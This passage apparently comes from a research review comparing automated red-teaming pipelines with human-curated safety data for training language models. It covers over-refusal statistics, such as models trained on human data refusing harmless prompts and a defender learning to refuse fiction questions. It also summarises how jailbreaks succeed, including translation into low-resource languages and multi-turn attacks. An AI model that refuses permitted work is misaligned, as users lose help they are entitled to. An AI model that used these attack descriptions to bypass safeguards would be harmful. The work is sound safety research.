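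Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Mistakes in applying the judge's rules are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers used the same rules, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rules are too strict.

The XSTest result also does not rule out other kinds of over-refusal. ARES disguises harmful requests as the work of lawyers, doctors or security specialists, while XSTest consists of short, plain questions. A model could pass XSTest and still refuse a real security specialist. K2-V2 showed a similar gap when it passed XSTest but refused harmless prompts written in a more elaborate style. Liang and colleagues could have tested this with harmless requests from the same invented professionals.

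The claim that ARES needs less data also depends on what it is compared with. Liang and colleagues call their 10,800 pairs the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, but *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reports that the dataset has 83,400 pairs, and Saha and colleagues used about 70,000. The PKU-trained model might have done better with more pairs.

### Automation or adaptation?

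PKU-SafeRLHF is human-supervised and fixed, while ARES data is machine-made and adaptive, so either contrast could explain a difference in results between them. The version of ARES that chose its ingredients at random throughout helps separate the two explanations, because its data is machine-made but not adaptive.

| Share of safe answers | Prompts not steered | Prompts steered towards weaknesses |
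|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised (PKU-SafeRLHF) | HarmBench 88%, StrongREJECT 94% | Not tested |
| Machine-made (ARES) | HarmBench 88%, StrongREJECT 91% | HarmBench 95%, StrongREJECT 97% |

Without steering, the machine-made data only matched the PKU data on HarmBench and did worse on StrongREJECT. ARES's whole advantage on these two tests therefore came from targeting the model's weaknesses. Replacing people with machines made the data cheaper and may have reduced the number of examples needed, but it didn't make the model safer.

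This inference is limited because the random version presumably still trained only on prompts that had exposed a failure, so it too used some information about the target model. Liang and colleagues also report only one figure for each condition, without repeated runs or margins of error, so the three-point difference on StrongREJECT could be noise. The six- and seven-point gains from steering are more convincing. The CHASE experiments, in which machines produced both sets of attacks, also support adaptation.

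But adaptive pipelines can differ a lot. Liang and colleagues also trained the target model on 3,000 prompts from each of the four red-teaming methods they had timed. They built their own versions of the other three methods, and this time they did not repair the reward model.

| Source of prompts | HarmBench, safe answers | StrongREJECT, safe answers | XSTest, safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
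| FLIRT | 81% | 87% | 16% |
| FERRET | 82% | 90% | 13% |
| APRT | 83% | 92% | 19% |
| ARES | 86% | 94% | 9% |

The four methods score within five points of each other on HarmBench, but the model trained on APRT prompts refused twice as many harmless requests as the one trained on ARES prompts. Self-MOA is based on APRT, so a developer who uses Self-MOA should check for over-refusal. Saha and colleagues list XSTest's 250 safe prompts among their tests, but their average for harmless prompts comes from two other sets totaling 150 prompts, and it measures helpfulness rather than how often the models refused.

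Repairing the reward model also seems to matter. ARES reached 86% on HarmBench with 3,000 prompts and the original reward model, but 91% with 2,000 samples and the repaired one. On DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should decline, the repaired reward model ranked the better answer first 94.8% of the time, up from 78.7%. Its accuracy on harmless XSTest prompts fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Some of the apparent advantage of a pipeline's data may therefore come from how well the data suits reward-model repair.

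Any safety benefit from automation alone should show up in SAGE-RT, the pipeline of Kumar and colleagues, because it generates its data without looking at the target model's failures. *Efficacy of the SAGE-RT Dataset for Model Safety Alignment* reports less toxicity, less bias and fewer harmful answers than with PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF, using a fraction of the data. The abstract gives no figures for these results, so they are weak evidence against the ARES experiment.

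Enkrypt AI, which developed SAGE-RT, also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells red-teaming and safety products. Its blog post *Novel Testing Approach Improves LLM Safety and Robustness* (2024) reports that training on SAGE-RT data removed nearly all unsafe outputs from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The post compares the trained model with the same model before training, so it doesn't show whether human-curated data would have done as well.

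### When only the labels change

Older studies come closer to isolating the labeller's effect, because they kept the prompts the same. Their results differ on whether human or automated labels make a model safer.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models on the same pairs of answers from HH-RLHF conversations, one with the original human preference labels and the other with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators judged 64% of answers harmless before this training, 76% after training with human labels and 88% after training with AI labels. In helpful conversation and summarization, evaluators liked the two kinds of model equally.

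So AI labels can make a model safer without any adaptation. But the human labels in HH-RLHF are noisy and come from crowdworkers who decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Lee and colleagues also measured harmlessness but not over-refusal, so evasive answers may explain part of the 88%.

Better human labels produced a different result at OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used annotators who had spent several months labelling similar prompts under detailed rules. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the annotators rated four answers from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer.

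The automated alternative used the same prompts and turned the rules into short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the method adds these estimates to the score from a reward model that knows only about helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

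Here $\phi_i$ is the probability that statement $i$ is true and $w_i$ is its weight. When the model should refuse a request, critical language lowers the total and a polite refusal raises it. A program sets the weights so that ideal answers in a set of machine-written examples score higher than flawed ones. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grading model's instructions.

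They trained models of about GPT-4's size with each method. Researchers on the team then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. A separate test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Training data | Safe answers, human ratings | Harmless prompts answered, human ratings | Safe answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
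| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With automated rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The model trained on human data was safer but over-refused far more often. On WildChat, it gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with about 4% for the model trained with automated rules. That measure uses the same kind of statements that guided the automated training. Llama Guard, an outside judge, also rated the human-data model safer, but found a smaller difference, with 1.2% of its answers unsafe compared with 4.8% for the automated one.

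Mu and colleagues prefer the automated method because it has the best F1 score, which combines safety and willingness to answer. The model trained with it scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety data and 95.8 for the model with no safety data. By this measure, adding human safety data made the model worse. However, F1 gives unsafe answers and needless refusals equal weight, and a developer whose product could draw dangerous requests would probably give unsafe answers more.

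Some of the over-refusal came from an avoidable gap in the human data. The first model trained on this data refused every harmless prompt in the test. The annotators had supplied too few examples of low-rated refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model never learned to penalize them. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, but more low-rated refusals might have improved the result further.

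In the same study, Mu and colleagues cut the human training data down to 518 answers, the number they had used to tune the automated grader. The model trained on this smaller set was slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal than the one trained with automated rules. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that if a developer has only a few hundred human labels, they do more good in tuning the grader than in training the model. Adding the automated rules to the reward model trained on human data also helped, reducing over-refusals by 16%.

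In *HRLAIF* (2024), ordinary AI feedback made a model win more comparisons, but the rate at which people found its answers satisfactory fell by 4.58%. The AI labeller was poor at judging whether some kinds of answer were correct. A hybrid method that made those labels more reliable raised the satisfaction rate by 2.08%. These tests concerned general answers more than safety, but an AI safety judge could make similar mistakes, for example by approving medical advice that sounds careful but is wrong.

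*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback in summarization and dialogue, though many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. The safety results only partly fit that description. AI labels did better than human data from loosely instructed crowdworkers, but human data from trained annotators with detailed rules produced the safest model in either study.

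### An old baseline, small models and a missing group

Both 2026 studies chose PKU-SafeRLHF as their human-supervised dataset, and it was easy to beat. Ji and colleagues released it in June 2024, with answers from Alpaca models that were already weak by then. Many of its pairs contain two unsafe answers, and neither study reports filtering those pairs out.

Self-MOA has another advantage because its models learn from their own answers, whereas the PKU-trained models learn from Alpaca's. *More is Less* (2025) tested this difference with 10,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF. Models became significantly safer when they trained on their own answers, ranked by a good reward model, than when they trained on answers from other sources. The prompts were the same fixed set each time, so a developer could get this benefit without an adaptive pipeline, by having the target model answer existing prompts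 and a judge label the new answers. Saha and colleagues did not test this, and it might have closed much of the gap. The problem is smaller in ARES, where the target model learns from its own answers in both cases and only the reward model trains on answers from elsewhere.

All the models in the two direct comparisons have 2 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models often start with better safety training, which leaves less to gain, and they may fail in ways that a small attacking model can't find. Some evidence suggests that adaptive attacks remain useful at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned through self-play and helped train OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which did well on a broad range of robustness tests. However, the attacker itself needed extensive training, and a small developer could not afford a project of that size.

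GPT-Red also found more working attacks than human red-teamers did, on goals and in environments that it had not trained on. This makes it less likely that people could find as many attacks as a good automated attacker. But more attacks don't necessarily make better training data, because people might find fewer weaknesses but choose ones that matter more to users. None of these studies compared a model trained on the human attacks with one trained on the automated attacks.

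The ARES experiment did not include that comparison, in which people would see where the target model fails, write new prompts aimed at those failures, and try again after each round of training, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. At the $1.30 per attack that Banerjee and colleagues assume, 4,000 attempts would cost about $5,200, compared with about $200 for the ARES samples. The $5,200 excludes the time of whoever runs the project.

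## What happens to safety data when the model or the rules change?

The comparisons of ARES and Self-MOA with human-supervised data used one version of each model and one set of rules, but a developer may change either. A newer base model may write very differently from the models that wrote the old responses. Fine-tuning the current model for a new task can weaken refusals it has already learned, so it may need safety data again. Changing the policy on what counts as unsafe can make old labels wrong even if the model stays the same.

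### A new target model

*More is Less*, which found that models learned safety best from their own answers to HH-RLHF prompts, gives fuller results for PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The researchers used two versions each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned every model on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. In the main experiment, they then applied DPO with the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts each time but took the responses from different sources. They measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests from a test called AdvBench. The averages across the six models were:

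| Preferred response | Rejected response | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's best | Target model's worst | 14.3% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22.2% |
| Original PKU-SafeRLHF pair | Original PKU-SafeRLHF pair | 25.7% |
| Best from a pool of six small models | Worst from the same pool | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o's | Target model's | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's | Target model's | 54.8% |
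| PKU-SafeRLHF's preferred response | Target model's | 56.5% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses. Training on the target model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models.

The source made almost no difference to general ability. When the researchers repeated the experiment with general prompts, average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by two points at most. The tables show no clear gain from mixing models, although the abstract says mixing improves these scores.

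The proposed explanation is that mixed pairs let the model take a shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were the preferred ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, and a simple classifier could separate the preferred and rejected responses almost perfectly. A model can reduce the loss on such pairs by writing more like GPT-4o, without learning what makes an answer harmful. Two responses from the same model have a similar style, so this shortcut is harder to learn.

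Nobody has identified the shortcut, though. For one of the mixed datasets, the researchers tried matching the lengths of the two responses, removing formatting quirks, and matching how relevant the responses were to the prompt. The attack success rate, originally 51%, stayed between 49% and 60%.

The table suggests that when developers update an old dataset, replacing both responses in each pair or neither is safer than replacing only one. The original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, in which Alpaca models wrote both responses, worked fairly well, but replacing only the rejected responses with the target model's own more than doubled the attack success rate. The study did not measure over-refusal, so some of the safest models may also have refused harmless requests.

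*CroCo* (2026) found a similar effect outside safety, in training models to work better in several languages. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after training on preference pairs it had generated itself. With pairs from a smaller model, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and some scores fell slightly.

Even a model's own responses become outdated as training changes the model. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of safe responses it had written. The fine-tuned model still behaved quite differently from the same model with a safety instruction in its prompt. Their method instead corrects the text the model is producing at each point in training.

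A model may also fail to produce any safe response to a prompt. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples several responses from the target model and drops the prompt if none is safe. This keeps the training data natural but removes the prompts on which the model most needs training. The forced refusals in *How I Aligned Your Model* avoid that problem.

### Fine-tuning the same model on something else

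Fine-tuning a safe model on a new task can make it less safe, even if the new data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) attributes this to changes in the parameters that safe behaviour depends on. Mixing some of the original safety data into the new training data helps, but few developers of open models publish their safety data.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get the model to generate a substitute. The name stands for "generative replay for safety alignment preservation", and the method works as follows:

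1. The pipeline tells the model that it has refused a request in one of 38 areas, such as theft or privacy violation, and asks it to repeat the request. It collects 512 attempts for each area.
2. Filters remove near-duplicates, requests that are off topic, and text that is unusually predictable or garbled.
3. The model answers the remaining requests, and the guard model WildGuard checks the answers.
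4. If WildGuard flags an answer as unsafe, the pipeline tells the model that the request is harmful and asks it to refuse. The refusal replaces the flagged answer.
5. The new safety examples make up 10% of the data for fine-tuning. Up to half of them are requests that the model originally answered unsafely.

The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, and ran each experiment three times. They compared the regenerated data with two public datasets, AEGIS and BeaverTails, keeping only responses labelled safe. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on four safety tests.

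| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data added | AEGIS added | BeaverTails added | Regenerated data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

Olmo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public. With that data added, 0.6% of its answers were harmful, so the regenerated data was about as good as the original.

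Adding BeaverTails to the training data left three of the models much less safe than adding no safety data. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noisy or low-quality examples. The age of the responses may also matter. They came from Alpaca-7B, an older model, and some of its "safe" answers may be safe only because they are vague. A newer model that learns to engage with such requests could give more useful help.

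Nearly all of GR-SAP's benefit for Llama came from correcting the model's failures, with little from replaying what it already knew. The unprocessed regenerated data reduced Llama's harmful answers only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Removing the flagged answers brought the figure down to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals brought it down to 0.6%. GR-SAP is therefore more like an adaptive pipeline than a replay method.

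These corrections could also cause over-refusal. One of the paper's examples of a harmful output is Llama agreeing to help a user with a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Training a model to refuse that request could make it less useful to novelists. The CHASE defender similarly learned to refuse questions about fiction. The study measured accuracy on the five tasks but not how often the models refused harmless requests, so developers using GR-SAP should check that themselves.

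Adding more regenerated data sometimes made the model less safe. When Llama was trained on mathematics with 30% safety data instead of 10%, its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much extra data weakens the model's ability to distinguish safe from unsafe content. The pipeline may also have run short of corrected examples, since WildGuard usually flags less than 10% of the answers.

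Generating and processing the data took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, which would cost about a dollar even at $5 an hour. The developer can reuse the data for later tasks. Accuracy on the new task usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral's fell by 9 points on one task, with large differences between runs.

### New rules

A preference pair records a judgement made under a particular policy. Suppose a company's model used to refuse all questions about drug doses, and the company now wants it to answer them for nurses. The old pairs mark the refusals as better, so training on them would teach the model to break the new policy. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that training falls behind policy changes because someone must first turn each new policy into curated data. A developer could put the policy in the prompt instead, but the paper reports that models follow a policy less reliably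 as it gets longer.

*Specalign* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) generates training data directly from written rules. It takes the rules from OpenAI's public model specification and labels each one by topic, by the stage of the conversation it governs, and by whether it encourages or forbids something. It then samples 8 to 13 rules to form a small specification with a fixed order of priority for settling conflicts.

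A planner model reads the rules and generates a plan for getting a model to break them. An attacker model writes a request, a defender model answers it, and a judge checks the answer against the rules. If the defender breaks a rule within five attempts, its answer becomes the rejected response. The target model then answers the same request with the rules in its prompt, and that answer becomes the preferred response. The attacker and defender swap roles after each successful attack.

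The two responses come from different models, a setup that worked badly in *More is Less*. SpecAlign reduced this risk by using a defender whose answers share many words with the compliant ones.

They made ten specifications and used each one to train three models separately. The average compliance score rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for gpt-oss-20b. Each specification needed only 277 to 720 pairs, or about $11 to $28 of data at the reported $0.0382 per pair, so a small developer could afford new data for every policy change.

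However, the experiment did not test a policy change. All ten specifications came from the same document, and each training run started from the same original model. Testing a change would require training a model on one version of the rules, reversing a rule, training that model again, and checking both the reversed rule and the ones that stayed the same. The retrained model might still follow the old version of the rule, or it might stop following rules that still apply.

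SpecAlign also does not replace general safety training. On requests from BeaverTails, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell only from 59% to an average of 52%. The published scores are all multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the test used 59 prompts and that these figures are imprecise.

A developer can also update the labels of an old dataset. Platforms that moderate users' posts have more experience with this, and they avoid relabelling everything. For *CoPE* (2025), a small model for labelling content, people reviewed only the items on which two sets of machine labels differed. At Pinterest, experts relabel a reference sample under the new policy to see what will change before anyone adjusts the automated systems (*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, 2026). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends recording the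 policy version used for each label.

A judge could label every response in the safety data under both the old and new rules, and people could check the responses whose labels changed. This should work for small amendments, but a completely new set of rules is harder. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a guard model that learned new rules in stages without full retraining, but it calls judging content under an unfamiliar regulatory system an open problem.

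### ReSI: a new recipe for each version of the model

GR-SAP and SpecAlign generate new data but always train on it in the same way. *ReSI*, short for "recursive safety improvement" (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), also chooses the training method again for each version of the model. It combines three existing ways of finding successful attacks with three ways of training on them.

One of the training methods teaches the model to criticise answers and judge whether they are safe. Another, based on a system called A3, teaches it to respond well to harmful requests and to harmless ones that look similar. The last, GRPO, rewards safe answers but not refusals of harmless requests.

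Each round has three stages:

1. **Red teaming.** The three attack methods, DARWIN, JailbreakSkill and MAGIC, rewrite harmful requests from WildJailbreak's training set and try them on the current model. GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps only the attacks that score 5, which means full compliance.
2. **Pilot runs.** ReSI tries each source of attacks with each training method, using 512 successful attacks and a short training run. It measures safety on 128 requests kept out of training, and the best two combinations at most go on to the next stage.
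3. **Full training.** The chosen combinations train on all the successful attacks from their source. If the result is not good enough, GPT-4o chooses from a list of fixes. It can add attacks from another source, harmless lookalikes or ordinary tasks, reduce the learning rate, or continue with GRPO.

A new version replaces the current model only if it passes three tests. Let $M_0$ be the original model, $M_t$ the current one, and $M_t^{\rho}$ the result of training $M_t$ with recipe $\rho$. The safety gain is the fall in attack success rate:

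$$g_t(\rho) = \text{ASR}(M_t) - \text{ASR}(M_t^{\rho})$$

ReSI accepts the new version only if

$$g_t(\rho) > 0, \qquad \text{BC}(M_t^{\rho}) \ge \text{BC}(M_0) - \epsilon, \qquad \text{IF}(M_t^{\rho}) \ge \text{IF}(M_0) - \epsilon$$

BC is benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model fully answers. IF is the model's instruction-following score, and $\epsilon$ is 3 percentage points. If several versions pass, ReSI keeps the one with the largest safety gain. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

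The safety test compares the new version with the current model, while the other two tests compare it with the original so that small losses don't add up over several rounds. If each round were allowed to lose 3 points relative to the previous one, three rounds could lose 9.

In Qwen's second round, for example, the minimum score for following instructions was 95% because the original model had scored 98%. Training on 4,092 examples produced a model that scored only 92%, so ReSI rejected it. Further training that model with GRPO raised the score to 96% and reduced the success rate of H-CoT, an attack on the model's step-by-step reasoning, from 26% to 4%. ReSI accepted this version.

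Zheng and colleagues tested ReSI on four models, and each model ended up with a different recipe. The last two columns show attack success rates before and after ReSI. X-Teaming is an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, and ReSI did not use it in training.

| Model | Accepted rounds | Recipe | WildJailbreak | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | Criticism, then GRPO, in both rounds, with a different attack source in each | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% |
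| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | Criticism, then GRPO; GRPO alone in the second round | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | A3-style training in every round, with more harmless examples in the last | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% |
| Safin-1 35B | 1 | A3-style training on WildJailbreak prompts | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

The average for X-Teaming fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. This drop is the best evidence in the study because the attack is new to the models and was not used to choose the recipes. A familiar benchmark can also greatly understate the remaining risk. Safin failed on 0.35% of WildJailbreak's requests but on 43.40% of X-Teaming's tasks.

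Fitting the recipe to the model seems to matter. MAGIC is also a complete training method that pits an attacker against a defender. On its own, it reduced X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen to 16.98%, the same rate as ReSI. But the rate was still 78.62% on Ministral and 97.48% on DeepSeek, so a developer who had tested MAGIC only on Qwen would have greatly overestimated how well it would work on DeepSeek.

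The models mostly kept their abilities, except for Ministral, whose score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2%. The acceptance rule did not check scientific knowledge, so it could not prevent this loss. Over-refusal changed little. Qwen and DeepSeek answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Ministral and Safin answered 2.8 points fewer.

The scoring is lenient because it counts an attack as successful only when the model complies completely. A model could therefore improve its result by giving partly harmful answers instead. Each result also comes from a single run, and the prompts used to choose recipes overlap with some of the final tests, though not with X-Teaming.

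ReSI has no comparison arm using human data, so it doesn't show whether human-written attacks, or a human-curated dataset with the same recipe search, would have worked as well. Such a loop could include people. *SURE* (2026) describes repeated rounds of data collection and training in which people correct the responses, and the share that needs correcting falls as the model improves.

ReSI would also be expensive for a small developer. It first runs three attack methods on the whole pool of requests, and its default limits then allow ten pilot runs and up to 16 full training runs in a round. A cheaper version could use one attack method, compare two training methods, and keep the acceptance rule, which adds little to the cost.

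### Does static data really age?

Researchers often say that static safety data goes out of date. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) gives three reasons why test sets do: developers fix the known failures, test prompts leak into training data, and attackers invent new methods. Leakage isn't a problem for data meant for training, but the CHASE experiments suggested that new attacks are, and *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) argues the same.

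Even a new dataset can miss a type of attack. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), models that handle both images and text lost over 40% of their safety in conversations with several turns, because their safety training data contained only single requests.

Safety data ages if the same dataset helps a newer model less than it helped an older one. The closest test of this is in the full results of *More is Less*, which include two successive versions of each model family. The table shows attack success rates after training on the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and on the model's own responses.

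| Models | PKU pairs, older version | PKU pairs, newer version | Own responses, older version | Own responses, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3.1 | 22% | 27% | 10% | 16% |
| Mistral 0.1 and 0.3 | 4% | 25% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen 2 and 2.5 | 35% | 41% | 27% | 29% |

The PKU pairs gave worse results on the newer version in all three families, but so did the models' own responses. The newer versions may have been harder to make safe. With 100 test prompts, only Mistral's rise from 4% to 25% is clearly too large to be chance. The table has no results from before DPO, so we can't tell how much either kind of data helped.

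GR-SAP's experiments suggest how safety data might age. Adding AEGIS greatly reduced harmful answers from Mistral, the least safe of the four models. It helped Qwen and Llama less and made Olmo 2, the safest, slightly worse. Fixed responses can improve a model whose own answers are less safe, but they can hold back one whose answers are already safer. If new models start out safer, old responses will gradually become less useful.

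New models are not always safer, however. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tried the same 400 HarmBench requests on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The requests succeeded 5.2% of the time on the first two generations, 11.3% on the third and 4.6% on the fourth. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) followed eight model releases and found that attack success rose between generations for GPT and Claude but fell for Pixtral and Qwen. An old set of plain requests can therefore reveal problems in a new model.

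Jailbreaks designed for a particular model seem to lose their value much faster. Mitra used an automated search to develop attacks against each Gemma generation. On average, these succeeded 12% to 34% of the time on the generation they were developed for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others, which is generally no better than the plain requests. The numbers are rough, because Mitra ran the search only three times per model and a larger judge confirmed just 74% of the harmful labels it checked. The drop still suggests that jailbreaks collected on an older model are a poor guide to a newer model's weaknesses.

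Old prompts can still make good training data. The harmful requests for Safin's only accepted round in 2026 came from WildJailbreak, which dates from 2024. ReSI selected the prompts that still worked on Safin and trained it on new responses. A small developer can do the same with any public dataset whose licence allows it, by running the old prompts on the new model, keeping those it answers badly and writing new responses to them. If the new model handles nearly all of the prompts safely, the developer should spend the rest of its budget on finding new attacks.

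## Does automation work in other languages and for disputed harms?

Most of the datasets, guard models and tests described so far are in English. A developer whose users write in Hausa or Telugu may find no human-curated safety data and have no money to commission any, so an automated pipeline may be the only source. The developer also can't count on a model's English safety training to work in those languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on languages that have little text and few datasets to train on. In one of those papers, Yong and colleagues (2023) translated harmful English prompts into such languages and got past GPT-4's defences 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

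### Three ways to carry safety into another language

The methods in the review change the training data, the training objective or the model's parameters.

Data methods translate or generate examples in the new language. For CultureGuard, language models wrote safety data adapted to local cultures, a classifier filtered it, and native speakers validated it. A guard model trained on the resulting 386,000 samples in nine languages did better in languages other than English than models trained on translated English data.

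Other methods try to transfer what a model learned in English. Bu and colleagues (2026) change the training objective so that a model represents the same meaning consistently across languages. Their method needs no example answers in the new language. Shin and Hwang (2026) find the layers that carry safety features in a well-aligned model and transplant them into a model built for the low-resource language, without any training.

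Transferring safety training from English to other languages takes little extra work, but it probably carries over only the harms that the model learned about in English. In Hausa, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b presented toxic local products as safe for humans, and English safety data is unlikely to mention those products. Lemofouet and colleagues found that researchers have barely tested these methods in African languages.

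Automated data can make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained open models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini, and in some cases jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because some refusals were ambiguous. Filtering them out reduced the damage.

### Does quality matter more than scale?

The review cites a Hindi experiment as evidence that data quality matters more than scale, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, translated 200,000 English training examples into Hindi, once with Llama 3.1 405B and once with Google Cloud Translation. Another model graded the translations, and a filter removed the roughly half that did not get full marks for qualities such as accuracy and fluency. The researchers then fine-tuned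 a 4-billion-parameter model on the English examples plus different amounts of Hindi.

| Hindi data added | Open questions (out of 5) | Mathematics | Following instructions | Multi-turn chat (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 30.1% | 44.2% | 3.44 |
| Llama, 40,000 filtered | 4.29 | 40.8% | 45.9% | 4.67 |
| Llama, 200,000 unfiltered | 4.18 | 43.4% | 43.8% | 4.43 |
| Google, 40,000 filtered | 4.24 | 37.5% | 44.7% | 4.37 |
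| Google, 200,000 unfiltered | 4.05 | 44.5% | 46.6% | 4.55 |

The small filtered set won on three of the four tests with Llama's translations, while the large unfiltered set won on three with Google's. When the researchers added DPO and compared all the filtered data with all the unfiltered data, the unfiltered data did better on three tests with either translator. Paul and colleagues conclude that filtering makes training more efficient and that noisy data does not necessarily hurt. However, they ran no safety tests, and a wrong label in safety data may do more harm than a clumsy sentence in a chat example.

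The model needed little Hindi data, which is the more useful result for a small developer. The first 20,000 Llama translations raised the mathematics score from 30% to 39%, and the gains levelled off at around 60,000.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful text, so a guard model picked out the safety examples, about 5% of the data, and the pipeline sent them to Google's translation service. The grading model generally rated Llama's translations higher, so the safety examples may have been translated less well.

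### Harmful prompts lose their force in translation

A translator that doesn't refuse may still soften the text. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Singlish, a Singaporean creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and other languages. The researchers prepared 20 human-checked translations into each of three languages and gave GPT-4o mini the most relevant ones as examples with each new sentence. People then rated 200 of the model's translations for meaning and tone. The researchers had also checked the examples automatically by translating each one back into Singlish and measuring its similarity to the original.

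| Target language | Automatic back-translation score (out of 100) | Human rating, machine translations (out of 5) | Human rating, checked examples (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

Of the three languages, Tamil had the best automatic score, which came from back-translation, and by far the worst human rating. Annotators said the Tamil versions often turned insults into polite phrases, even when the meaning was correct. Only two people rated the Tamil, and they marked strictly, but they still rated the machine translations well below the checked examples.

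Softened prompts can damage safety data in two ways. If a prompt loses its harmful content but keeps its "harmful" label, training on it teaches the model to refuse polite questions. Including such prompts in a test set makes the model look safer than it is.

### Judges agree on refusals but not on safety

The next problem is labelling the answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models as judges. GPT-4o mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions on matters such as credit scores, hiring and visas, and 56 requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. Google Translate put the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about every answer.

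The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Question about the answer | Advice, English | Advice, Telugu | Violence, English | Violence, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
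| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The judges gave the same safety label to English advice 74% of the time. If 85% of all labels are "safe", judges that label at random in that proportion will agree about 75% of the time. Developers who compare judges should therefore calculate alpha as well as the percentage agreement.

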